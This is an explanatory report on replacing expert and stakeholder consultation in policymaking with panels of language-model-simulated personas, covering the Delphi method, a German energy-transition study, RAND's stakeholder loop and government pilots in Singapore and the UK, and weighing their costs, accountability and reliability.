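# Replacing expert consultation with synthetic expert panels in policymaking

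## What does consulting experts do for a government, and what is a synthetic panel?

A synthetic expert panel is a group of simulated experts or stakeholders whose estimates, arguments or votes serve as policy advice. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, plays the members. Someone writes a description of, say, an energy economist or a dairy farmer, the model answers questions in that role, and policymakers use its answers in place of a real economist's or farmer's. Whether this substitution works depends on why the government would have consulted the real people.

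Governments have long paid for advice. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, described an "Advice Community" of staff advisers and outside consultants, from universities, industry and nonprofit bodies, who supply information, predictions and analysis to decision-makers. Norman Dalkey worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in California that began in 1948 as an adviser to the US Air Force. He wrote that some of the advice rests on solid science, but a great deal of it is opinion. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, placed opinion between knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, and speculation, which has little or none. In practice, a question is a matter of opinion when several equally competent people answer it differently. A minister who asks only one of them can't tell how many of the others would disagree.

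### Committees, elicitation and consultation

A standing advisory committee is a permanent body of outside specialists who consider questions in their field as they arise. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation has advised UK health ministers since 1963. On 2 December 2020 it published the order in which people should receive Covid-19 vaccines, starting with care-home residents and their carers. Wei Shen Lim, who chaired its Covid-19 work, explained the order to reporters that day.

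Committees usually reach a common view through discussion, and Dalkey listed the problems this causes. The member who talks most sways the rest, whether or not that member knows the most. Irrelevant talk obscures relevant points, and the group pressures everyone to compromise.

Structured expert elicitation tries to avoid these faults by recording experts' judgements as estimates, each with its uncertainty stated, under rules the organisers fix in advance. It suits quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the probability of a severe nuclear accident. These accidents are too rare for their probability to be worked out by counting them. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG-1150 study of five nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

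In a stakeholder consultation, a government asks the people and organisations that a proposal would affect for their views, sometimes because the law requires it. In late 2018 the UK's environment department asked the public, businesses and campaign groups whether to ban plastic straws, drink stirrers and plastic-stemmed cotton buds in England. The ban took effect in 2020, but pharmacies may still sell plastic straws and cafés may provide them on request, because some disabled people cannot drink safely without them.

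### The Delphi method, round by round

The best-known form of expert elicitation is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. RAND researchers devised it in the early 1950s and first applied it to nuclear war. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, which asked them to choose industrial targets and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, and their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs.

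By the last round the largest estimate was only about three times the smallest, but the experts' lists of what to bomb were still quite different, and steel was the only industry on all of them. RAND kept the study secret for about ten years. The public account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), describes the method's purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion that a group of experts could reach.

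Brown explains the procedure with a question simplified from a later RAND study: what will the world's population be in 2000?

1. Each expert writes down an estimate alone, and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The organisers work out the median, which is the middle answer, and the interquartile range, which is the span of the middle half of the answers.
2. The experts see those two figures, revise their estimates if they wish, and give reasons. In the RAND study the low estimates rested on such things as wider use of birth control, growing prosperity and deaths from war and disease. The high ones rested on medical advances, slow acceptance of contraception and better farming.
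3. The organisers send round the new median and range with a summary of the reasons on each side. The experts say which arguments fail to convince them, and why.
4. The experts see the counter-arguments and the latest figures, and each gives a final estimate. The median of these is the panel's answer.

Experts on a Delphi panel don't meet or know whose argument is whose, so loud or senior colleagues have less influence. Some pressure towards the middle remains. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) sets out a version in which only experts whose answers fall outside the middle half have to defend or reconsider them. Later practice has softened this. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends five to 20 experts from different specialisms, two or three rounds, and reasons from every panellist. The method has also spread well beyond the military,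 and *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) names medicine as its most notable user today.

Opinions nearly always converge over the rounds, but it is less certain that they converge on the truth. In a small 1964 RAND experiment described by Brown, staff answered almanac questions with known answers. One group saw feedback between rounds, and a control group answered twice without it. The feedback group reached a sharper consensus, but after two rounds it was no more accurate than the control group. In *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

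Rowe and Wright's later tally was more favorable to Delphi. Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and equally well in one. Compared with a plain average of separate answers given without feedback, they did better in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Many of these experiments used students and simplified procedures, so they are an imperfect guide to a panel of real specialists. They suggest that structured questioning usually beats a meeting and often beats a simple average, but they give no reason to treat agreement among panelists as proof that an answer is right.

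### Four things that consultation supplies

Most obviously, consulting experts gives a government information. Experts know things that officials do not, and several experts together know more than one. For numerical estimates, Dalkey gives a weak guarantee that the panel's median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel. If the true figure is above the median, everyone who answered below the median missed by more than the median did, and the same holds in reverse if the true figure is below. But Dalkey also notes that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members. If all of them share a mistake, the median contains it too.

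A panel also shows where experts disagree. Dalkey considered a spread of opinion in the final round the normal outcome of a Delphi exercise, and Rowe and Wright warn against running extra rounds to force a consensus when panellists have good grounds for their different forecasts. In the RAND experiments of 1968, Dalkey found that the average error of a group's answer rose in proportion to the spread of its members' answers. The correlation for individual questions was only 0.26, so a narrow spread did not guarantee a good answer. Still, an official who receives only the median lacks a rough guide to how far to trust it.

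Consultation lets the people affected by a policy speak for themselves. If a government plans to ban plastic straws, someone who needs a bendable straw to drink may tell officials something they had missed. That person is also asking officials to take the need into account, and would be entitled to ask even if every official already knew about it. A specialist in plastic waste can report that disabled people object to the ban but cannot object for them, so expertise is no substitute for hearing from them.

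Last, consulting experts gives a government named people whom others can question. Reporters could ask Lim why care homes came first, and he had to have an answer. The three practices differ most on this point, and Delphi is the weakest of them. Dalkey considered spreading responsibility one of the purposes of a group, and he praised anonymity because it let panellists share responsibility and so speak more freely. But no single expert has to answer for the median, so whoever commissioned and ran the exercise has to defend it. Simulating a Delphi panel therefore gives up less accountability than simulating a committee would, because the human version had less to begin with.

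### What makes a panel synthetic

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The base model of a synthetic panel is the language model that plays its members. Lorenz and Fritz tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, among others. Engineers often use "base model" more narrowly, to mean a language model that has not yet had the further training.

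A persona is a written description of the person a model is asked to play. In an early all-machine Delphi study, *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) gave each simulated expert a randomly drawn nationality, education, type and field of experience, and specialism. They put these details in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, played every expert and the organiser, so the panellists differed only by a few lines of text and any chance variation in the model's answers.

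Personas can also be based on real individuals. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded attributes of one respondent to the European Social Survey. They then had two models answer attitude questions as these personas. Researchers call such simulated publics silicon samples.

Market researchers use some of these terms differently. *Terms of engagement*, a guide from the Market Research Society's magazine Research Live, defines a synthetic panel as a large sample of virtual survey respondents and a synthetic persona as a portrait of a consumer segment. Some of those panels are built by using software to extend a smaller sample of real answers. In policymaking, a synthetic panel can be as small as five simulated experts and may involve no human answers.

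Synthetic panels are easy to confuse with two other uses of AI in consultation. In the first, software summarises what real people said, as the UK government's tool Consult does when it sorts replies to public consultations into themes. In the second, AI assists real experts. *AI tools as science policy advisers* (Allegra, Tyler and colleagues) discusses tools that would sift and condense scientific evidence for policymaking, with humans still involved. A poor summary can omit a minority's objection or an important study, but in both uses a person has given a view that someone can check the summary against.

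A synthetic panel replaces human experts with simulated ones. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of a Delphi exercise, language models fill every role, including the mediator's, and humans only specify the problem. If the summary of an ordinary consultation is wrong, readers can go back to the experts' original replies. A synthetic panel leaves them only the model, the personas and the question to examine. In mixed designs, real experts review or overrule the simulated ones at chosen steps, and each contribution can be attributed to whoever made it. The rest of this report covers replacement.

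### Simulated experts and simulated stakeholders

Synthetic panels can replace people in two jobs, judging how factors affect each other and choosing between options, and a study of Germany's energy transition shows both. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, first had an AI model play five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international setting. These experts chose 15 factors that will shape the transition up to 2050 and judged how strongly each one affects the others. A computer simulation turned their judgements into possible pathways. A panel of simulated stakeholders then picked its preferred pathway, making trade-offs such as public acceptance against the speed of building. Finally, the AI model, again playing experts, translated the choice into numbers for energy models.

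The experts in that design answer questions about what is true or likely, and the stakeholders say what they want. Dalkey made much the same distinction between factual statements and value judgements. He left open whether the two differ in principle but was sure that they differ greatly in practice. Simulations of them also have to be checked in different ways. A simulated expert's estimate of hydrogen prices in 2035 can be compared with real experts' estimates now and with the real price later. But if a simulated householder objects to a new power line, the only way to check the answer is to ask the people who live near the line whether they object too.

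Some questions belong to both kinds. Experts often have to say both what a policy would do and whether it is wise, so their answer mixes a forecast with a preference about who should bear the cost. If a panel of simulated economists recommends a higher carbon tax, the recommendation combines the two, and an official would have to separate them before checking either.

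## How does a synthetic panel arrive at its advice?

A synthetic panel follows a procedure that its designers write in advance, and much of its advice depends on how they set up each step. Ross and Ross's study of Germany's energy transition is a good example because it covers the whole process, from an open question to figures for an energy model. Andrew Ross works at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, and Alan Ross works at Google, whose Gemini 3 Flash Preview is the base model for every expert and stakeholder.

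Germany aims to reach net zero by 2045, which means emitting no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the air. The study examines which futures up to 2050 are plausible.

### Five simulated experts fill in a table

The first stage imitates an expert workshop, with Gemini playing all five experts, each assigned a field. The policy expert, for example, covers carbon pricing and permits, and the society expert covers public acceptance, land-use conflicts and labour. All five get the same short briefing on the scope, time horizon and terminology, with instructions to add what they know from their own fields. That knowledge comes from Gemini's training.

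The workshop has five steps:

1. The panel confirms the scope and the rules of discussion.
2. It chooses the factors that matter most, up to a fixed maximum. It starts from a catalogue of factors but may reword them or go beyond it. This panel settled on 15, including the strictness of climate policy, the extent of renewable energy and the role of hydrogen.
3. It defines three possible states for each factor, such as low, medium and high.
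4. It scores how far each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another, from -3 (hinders strongly) to +3 (helps strongly). It also rates its confidence in every score from 1 to 5.
5. It sets each factor's state in 2025, the combinations of states to forbid, and the rules by which factors change over time.

The fourth step is by far the largest. Fifteen factors make 210 pairs, counting each direction separately, and each pair needs nine scores, for a total of 1,890. The model produces the scores in batches because it can process only a limited amount of text at once, and prompts between batches include a reminder of the task.

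For every item, each simulated expert gives a position and reasons, and then the experts argue. They are instructed to be critical and not to agree too quickly, but they must end with one agreed answer and a short justification. The transcript keeps any dissent, but the next stage uses only the agreed answer.

Some of these answers are contestable claims about politics. One is that governments are more likely to tighten climate policy after poor results than to relax it after good ones, and the panel's scores include that difference. Another rates Germany's progress on emissions in 2025 as medium, on the grounds that the country had already made substantial cuts but its 2030 targets were at risk and net zero by 2045 was not secure. A real panel might have reached the same conclusions, but its members could also have disputed either one from experience.

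### How the scores decide which futures are consistent

The table is the input to Cross-Impact Balance analysis, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart originated in 2001. His paper *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) describes it as a way to build scenarios from experts' qualitative judgements without advanced mathematics. Human experts normally supply the scores.

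A scenario assigns one state to every factor. The score of any state is the sum of the influences on it from all the other factors, each in its assigned state:

S(state) = C₁(state) + C₂(state) + … + Cₙ(state)

Here C₁ is the number in the table for the first factor's influence on that state, C₂ is the number for the second factor's influence, and so on. A scenario is consistent when every factor is in its highest-scoring state or in one tied for highest.

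Take an invented case in which only two factors affect renewables. Policy stringency is high and public acceptance is low.

| Influence on renewables | Score for "high" | Score for "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High policy stringency | +2 | -2 |
| Low public acceptance | -1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | -1 |

"High" totals +1 and "low" totals -1, so a scenario with these policies, this level of acceptance and few renewables would be inconsistent. If the panel instead scored low acceptance as a much bigger obstacle, at -3 for "high" and +3 for "low", the totals would become -1 and +1, and this one simulated judgement would reverse the result.

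The judgement has such a large effect partly because it changes two numbers at once. Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores in each such row add up to zero, since anything that helps one state holds back its alternatives. The calculation doesn't require this rule, but following it makes the scores more logical.

A full scenario is consistent only if every factor passes the same test, and few combinations do. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. Fifteen factors with three states each have more than 14 million combinations, so nobody could tell from one score which scenarios it will allow or rule out.

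The panel can also exclude futures directly. Andrew Ross's software for these calculations, *PyCIB* (Ross, 2025), lets users forbid pairs of states, and its sample code forbids high policy stringency together with low public acceptance. That rule would exclude the invented case whatever the scores. Consistency therefore means only that a scenario agrees with the panel's scores and rules. If the scores are wrong, a consistent scenario can be wrong too, and Ross and Ross warn that it can also be unconvincing as a story.

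### From one table to 10,000 pathways

To get futures that develop over time, Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. Each run produced a sequence of scenarios, called a pathway.

A run begins by changing the scores at random, because the panel may have got them wrong. The changes tend to be larger when the panel is less confident. The standard deviation is 0.2 for scores with the highest confidence rating and 1.5 for those with the lowest. The variation also increases for later years, and by 2050 it is one and a half times as large as in 2025.

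Within each five-year period, the computer moves the factors to their highest-scoring states. Each move can change the scores for other factors, so the computer repeats the process until the states stop changing or start to repeat in a loop. A few factors, including policy stringency and public acceptance, instead change by chance between periods, with probabilities that the panel has set, and stay fixed while the others adjust.

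The confidence ratings can matter as much as the scores. In the first version of the invented case, "high" beat "low" by two points. Random changes will almost never reverse that result if all four scores have top confidence, but if the two acceptance scores have the lowest confidence instead, "low" wins in roughly one draw in seven. The range of futures an official sees depends partly on the model's own confidence ratings.

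The simulation also adds random shocks to the table and to the totals to see which scenarios survive. The simulated panel chose the size of these shocks, so it helped set the test of its own work. Because the shocks to the table change each score independently, they are a reasonable check for scattered mistakes but a poor one for bias in the base model. If Gemini generally overestimates public resistance, many scores will be wrong in the same direction, and independent shocks will seldom reproduce that.

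Across the 10,000 runs, the share of pathways in line with net zero grows towards 2050. Ross and Ross explain that this shift comes from the panel's judgements that progress on policy, renewables and the grid adds support for the net-zero state. The share would therefore be a forecast of Germany's chances only if the scores and probabilities were right.

### Ten simulated stakeholders choose one pathway

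A different panel then chooses between pathways. Its ten personas represent regulators, industry, civil society, grid operators, researchers, consumers, investors, labour, the regions and the environment. The panel sees only some of the 10,000 runs. An initial selection favours pathways that are common or that differ from one another, and a screening step removes those that develop implausibly, such as by reversing earlier progress. The panel narrows the rest to four and compares them closely.

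The panel also has instructions to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050, and it may pick another only if it justifies the exception. At least two of the candidate pathways must reach the best emissions outcome by 2050. The panel's choice of a net-zero pathway is therefore weak evidence that real stakeholders would want one.

To compare the four pathways, the panel agrees on criteria such as feasibility, ambition and cost. Each stakeholder divides a total weight of 1 among the criteria according to how much each matters to them. The whole panel then gives each pathway a single score from 1 to 5 on each criterion. A pathway's value to a stakeholder is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the stakeholder's weight for that criterion. Its final value is the plain average across all ten stakeholders.

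Suppose there are only two stakeholders, industry and civil society, and two criteria, speed and public acceptance. Industry weights speed at 0.7 and acceptance at 0.3, and civil society does the reverse. Pathway A scores 5 for speed and 2 for acceptance, and pathway B scores 3 for speed and 5 for acceptance.

| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to industry | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Value to civil society | 2.9 | 4.4 |
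| Average | 3.5 | 4.0 |

B ranks first, although industry prefers A. Only the average weights affect the ranking, so two stakeholders who both gave each criterion a weight of 0.5 would produce the same averages. An official who sees only the final values can't tell whether the panel agreed or was split. The German study records each stakeholder's weights, so a reader can see any disagreement about them. But all ten stakeholders share the same scores, so civil society can't give a pathway a lower score than industry does for public acceptance.

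The simulated stakeholders discuss the ranking before agreeing on a choice. In this run, industry initially prioritized rapid grid expansion, while civil society gave more weight to public acceptance and limits on land use, and they eventually compromised.

### The chosen pathway and its numbers

The panel chose a pathway in line with net zero, in which hydrogen plays a limited role and the stringency of climate policy stays at medium until 2040 and rises to high in 2045. Policy stringency is one of the factors that change by chance, so the timing of that rise was random, and no simulated expert recommended it. Public acceptance also changes by chance, rising by 2030 and falling back in 2050. An official who read the result as advice to delay stricter policy until 2045 would mistake a random draw for an expert judgement.

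Three more simulated experts, specialising in climate-economy models, energy-system models and data, turn the pathway into numbers. They agree on a figure for each state of a factor, such as one carbon price for medium policy stringency and a higher one for high stringency. The computer then looks up the figure for each period. The experts review the results, override them if needed, and add low and high estimates, a few extreme cases for 2050 and two or three alternative pathways.

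This method makes the numbers easy to trace, but it also produces sudden jumps. For example, the carbon price stays flat through 2040 and then rises in 2045. Ross and Ross accept that such jumps may be implausible for some models, and they smooth the curves in their charts. The workshop also doesn't check basic accounting, such as whether electricity's share of energy use matches the figures for total demand, although users can add that check afterwards.

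The pathway's story doesn't fit its numbers well either. The written summary describes a decisive shift in 2035, but in the account of the figures, emissions and the carbon price don't change until 2040. The earlier screening was also supposed to remove late rushes without a credible explanation. A human energy modeller would probably have questioned both points. The study's design allows a person to step in at any stage, but nobody did in this run.

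Ross and Ross have published the full transcript, which is more than 250,000 words long, with their data. Someone who doubts a score can look up the argument behind it, which is rarely possible after a human workshop. Because the same model produced both the argument and the score, reading the argument can show that the score is badly reasoned but can't establish that it is right.

### One model and one answer per item

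Ross and Ross didn't give the same task to a human panel, so their study shows that the procedure runs from start to finish but not whether real energy experts would have chosen similar factors or scores.

The German panel must give a single consensus on each item, which makes the result harder to judge. Unlike a Delphi exercise, it reports only one score and one confidence rating, both from the same model, rather than a spread of separate answers. A low confidence rating may reflect a real dispute among energy experts, but it may equally reflect how Gemini tends to rate its own confidence. Lorenz and Fritz's Delphi version, with five personas and two rounds, produces numerical estimates that they could compare with those of human experts.

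Simulated debate doesn't guarantee independent views. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the majority view at the end of simulated discussions usually matched the base model's answer to a direct question. Using several models may help. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated policy deliberations with small models and measured how heavily first choices clustered on one option. Giving each role its own model cut that concentration from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. More varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate, but the drop suggests that some of the agreement on a single-model panel comes from the model. Ross and Ross mention that each expert could run on a different model, but they used one model throughout.

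### RAND's simpler loop

A synthetic panel doesn't need a table of scores. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a method that fits in a prompt. The user writes down the policy's objectives, the limits on resources, the risks to reduce and a description of each virtual stakeholder. The model then goes through a loop:

1. It drafts a policy.
2. Playing each virtual stakeholder in turn, it criticises the draft and suggests changes.
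3. It keeps the changes that raise overall satisfaction with the draft and writes a new version.
4. The virtual stakeholders review the new version, and the cycle repeats.

The idea comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to make decisions under constraints. When a problem has too many possible solutions to check them all, a program can start with one and improve it step by step. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), the longer paper on the same project, therefore describes the result as approximately optimised. This kind of search can get stuck on a draft that every small change makes worse, even if a completely different policy would be better.

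RAND tried the method on a strategy to reduce violent crime. The resulting draft was much more detailed, and closer to the evidence, than the one the model wrote when simply asked for a strategy. The project was a very small pilot, and RAND considers such drafts fit only to start a discussion among people. A draft used that way only has to be better than having no draft, which is a much easier standard to meet than replacing a panel's advice.

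The loop is quicker to set up than the German system but harder to inspect. In the German study, a reader can change one score and recalculate which scenarios are consistent. In RAND's loop, the model judges whether a change raises overall satisfaction, and there is no equation to check. Overall satisfaction can also rise while some groups end up worse off. For example, the model could keep a change to the crime strategy that pleases the police and shopkeepers but makes things worse for teenagers whom officers often stop, and the final draft might not mention the teenagers' objection.

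### What people decide before the panel starts

In both systems the model writes the arguments, but people set the terms on which it does so. They make at least five choices.

| What people set | Ross and Ross | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Five experts, ten stakeholders and three modelling specialists | Virtual stakeholders, each with key concerns |
| Briefing | Scope, time horizon, terminology and a catalogue of factors | Objectives, resource limits, needs and risks |
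| Question | Which futures are consistent, and which pathway is best, with a preference for net zero | What strategy would reduce violent crime |
| Options | A maximum number of factors, and only pathways that pass the screening | Changes that the virtual stakeholders suggest |
| Rule for combining answers | One consensus per item, then an equal average of the stakeholders' weights and a discussion | Keep changes that raise overall satisfaction |

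Someone also has to choose the base model. Designers can have the model make some of the other choices, as Ross and Ross did when they let the simulated experts select the 15 factors, but a person still decides to allow this.

Organisers of human panels make most of these choices too, but human panellists can object to them. A real energy economist who thinks the question is badly framed can say so, refuse to answer or complain in public afterwards. A simulated economist may criticise the question if the prompt invites criticism, but the designer decides whether to invite it and what to do with it. But a designer can also change a persona or a weight and rerun the whole panel within days, which would be far too expensive with real experts. Ross and Ross propose using their system this way to test how having more campaigners or industry representatives on the panel would change the pathway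 it selects.

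## Why would a government or think tank use one?

The main attraction of a synthetic panel is that consulting real experts is slow and expensive. Theodore Gordon, who worked on RAND's first published Delphi study, estimates in his guide *The Delphi Method* (2009) that one round easily takes three weeks, and three rounds take at least three to four months, including preparation and analysis. Most panels have 15 to 35 members. Organisers can expect only 35% to 75% of invitees to accept, and some of those will drop out.

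Specialists may also charge several hundred dollars an hour, according to Lorenz and Fritz. If 20 of them each spend ten hours on a study at $300 an hour, their fees alone come to $60,000. Few questions justify an effort on the scale of the NUREG-1150 nuclear study. Small organisations can't afford a panel, and in fast-changing fields such as cybersecurity the answer may arrive too late. A synthetic panel costs little more than the computing time and can finish within days.

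### Rerunning a panel and reading its record

An expert study reflects the evidence available at the time, and if new evidence appears a year later, there is rarely money to bring the panel back. Lorenz and Fritz simulated a 2019 study in which experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels. They then gave the simulated experts observations published after the original study and asked again, without having to recruit or pay anyone.

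A government or think tank could also use a synthetic panel to test which evidence an estimate depends on. In one exercise, simulated experts estimated how often various AI systems would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Their estimates improved greatly when the briefing named the systems, but a description of the tasks alone hardly helped. Few organisers could ask real experts to answer the same question four times with different parts of the briefing missing, and the experts couldn't forget what they had already read.

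The written record helps to find mistakes in the question. On one ransomware question, the simulated panel's estimates differed consistently from those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz read the panel's reasons, found that the question was ambiguous, reworded it and got estimates consistent with the human ones. But they knew to look for a problem because they had the human answers, and an official with only the synthetic panel might never have noticed it.

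Reruns also depend on having the same model. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes software that sorts replies to public consultations. Its developers found that small changes in the prompts altered the results, and they had to rework and retest the prompts whenever they upgraded the model. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, warns that outages, sudden changes to a model or pressure from its supplier could change a government's decisions. A department that wants to reproduce its advice in two years needs to keep the prompts and secure access to the same version of the model.

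A synthetic panel can save every argument and revision, whereas committee minutes may record the agreed view and leave out who objected and why. The improvement over a Delphi panel is smaller, because Delphi organisers already collect written reasons, and Gordon considers the reasons for disagreement useful even when the experts never converge.

### The faults of human panels

Human panels have other weaknesses. Organisers often find members by asking experts to recommend other experts, which Gordon warns can produce a clique. Searching the literature misses people who know the subject but haven't published on it. Ministers can also pick members for their views, as the US energy secretary did in 2025 when he chose five critics of mainstream climate science to review it.

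In a meeting, people also hesitate to abandon an opinion they have already stated in front of colleagues. Delphi's anonymity helps with that, but Gordon accepts that people with extreme opinions have more work to do because they must write out their reasons, and that some will change their answer to avoid it. He also cautions that one panel's results don't predict what a different panel would conclude.

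Human experts may agree with a panel to protect their reputation or please a senior colleague. Simulated experts don't have these motives, although they can still agree falsely if they share a base model. A designer can also rerun a synthetic panel with different members, while most governments can afford only one human panel.

### When the alternative is no advice at all

Governments make many decisions without consulting any panel. Laura Gilbert, a former head of data science at 10 Downing Street, has more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" write a policy there overnight for announcement in the morning. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), she blames the failure of such policies on questions nobody asked, especially of the people who would have to carry them out.

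For those four men, the realistic alternative to a synthetic panel was no panel. A simulated prison governor or benefits adviser might have raised an objection none of them had considered, which they could have checked with a phone call in the morning. To be useful, the panel would only have had to produce some good questions among the bad ones. This is probably the best argument for synthetic panels, because it doesn't require them to be as good as real experts.

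It has limits, though, as one of Gilbert's own examples shows. In 2014 the UK's Ministry of Justice began a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders in the community. It gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results, without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. In 2016 a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model could not work. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. The ministry went ahead despite plenty of expert objections, so it would probably have ignored a synthetic panel's objections too.

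Comparing a synthetic panel with no advice is also fair only when the government would otherwise have had none. If a department buys a panel for overnight decisions and then uses it for a reform that takes two years, the fair comparison is with a real consultation, which the department had time to hold.

### From reading evidence to replacing advisers

The first proposals for AI in science advice were modest. Writing in *Nature* in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Allegra and colleagues saw AI as a way to help science advisers get through the research, but only with safeguards.

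A year later Petr Špecián, a philosopher in Prague, made the case for substitution. In *Machine Advisors* (2024), he asks whether a democratic assembly would solve problems better if language models replaced its human expert advisers. He leaves out teams of humans and AI because he thinks they would lose much of the benefit.

He first argues that expert help is hard to get. Good specialists are scarce, particularly in poorer countries, and need booking in advance. Universities reward them for publishing rather than for public service. A model is available immediately, for as long as anyone wants, and every member of the assembly can question it at the same time.

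Špecián also sees three difficulties in getting usable advice from human experts. They struggle to explain their work to people without their background. They face pressure from interest groups, the public and their own peers, so representatives find it hard to steer them towards the question that matters. And each knows one narrow field, while problems such as AI regulation involve computer science, economics and law. A model can explain a technical paper in everyday terms, answer follow-up questions and draw on all three fields, and it has no career to advance or industry funding to protect.

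The last two points are weaker than they look. Representatives who can steer a model towards the question they care about can also steer it away from an awkward question that a stubborn human expert might have insisted on raising. Although a model has no career, the company that trains it has commercial interests. Špecián accepts that a model's output is never free of values. He worries more about a model imposing its values on the assembly than about invented facts.

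His main safeguards are debate and majority voting, which already protect assemblies against bad human advice. He would also use specially trained models, teach representatives how to question them, and hold hearings in which several AI advisers argue and dissent. Those hearings are the closest his proposal comes to a synthetic panel. He did not test any of this, so his paper gives reasons to try machine advisers but no evidence that they work.

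Špecián assumed that models could pass on knowledge but not do their own research, which is no longer true of the best ones. The help with reading that Allegra and colleagues hoped for now exists. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports on pilots of a tool from Nesta, a UK innovation charity, that finds and summarises policy research. Forty people at the health department and ten at the Cabinet Office have used it. One health department researcher said it saved a great deal of time finding out what other countries had tried, but understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

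Synthetic panels are an attempt to speed up that remaining part by having the model make the judgements too.

### Who uses them now

The best-documented government tool is Echo, which Singapore's government technology agency built to test announcements before publication. An official pastes in a draft, and personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans react to it. The personas draw on transcripts of real focus groups. According to GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026, focus groups can take months to organise, and what one agency learns from them often doesn't reach other agencies.

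The team tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement, a three-year, S$2 billion scheme to share the cost of pay rises for lower-wage workers. The small-business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulation and the effect on staffing. A persona called the critical intellectual asked what would be different after the three years. An official could answer the business owner's objections with clearer wording, but the intellectual's question is about the policy itself.

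GovTech calls these reactions hypotheses and wants to use them to sharpen focus groups without reducing the number of groups. Its account is first-hand and frank about the limits, but it describes early testing and doesn't compare Echo's reactions with the public's response to a real announcement. Employers had raised the business owner's concerns in earlier focus groups, so Echo's value in that case was in reminding officials of them.

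The evidence from UK consultancies is thinner. The PSC's *Top Use Cases for Synthetic User Research* reports a pilot in which simulated participants scored options for a public service, and says their scores "closely matched" those from a real workshop. The PSC sells this kind of work, and it gives no figures, so readers can't judge how close the match was. It still recommends synthetic scoring for decisions where nuance matters less, but says the method doesn't replace human judgement.

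In May 2025, *Civil servants turn to AI ministers to test policy plans* reported that officials from the education department, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office had signed up to talk to AI copies of ministers. A company called Nostrada.ai makes the copies from politicians' social media posts, press quotes and speeches in parliament. This is the least reliable of the reports, because it comes from Steerpike, the gossip columnist of the British political magazine *The Spectator*, and names no officials. Signing up also doesn't show that anyone changed a policy because of the service. At best, a copy of a minister can predict whether the real one will like a proposal, not whether it would work.

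Documented cases of a government or think tank replacing a real expert panel with a synthetic one and acting on its advice are rare, and the examples here are not among them. Among think tanks, RAND's small pilot on violent crime produced drafts for people to discuss, and Nesta's tool searches for evidence without simulating anyone. Parliaments use AI for other tasks. Stokel-Walker reports that Italy's Senate uses it to group similar amendments and that New Zealand's legislative drafters have tested it for writing explanatory notes.

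### How much can a government save without replacing anyone?

The UK government's Consult tool is a useful test of the cost argument because it makes consultation cheaper without replacing the people who respond. It groups consultation responses into themes, officials edit and approve the list of themes, and language models then match each response to them. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

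The £240 leaves out the experts' time. The government values 75,000 days of manual analysis at £20 million, or about £267 a day. At that rate, the checking came to roughly £800, so the sorting still cost only about £1,000 in total, not counting the cost of building the tool.

Consult probably sorted fewer than 50,000 responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, received 50,114, but 48,345 of them came through campaigns by four organisations. It considered 4,146 of those separately because they didn't follow its questionnaire. Policy experts still did the part of the exercise most like consulting experts, reading the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one.

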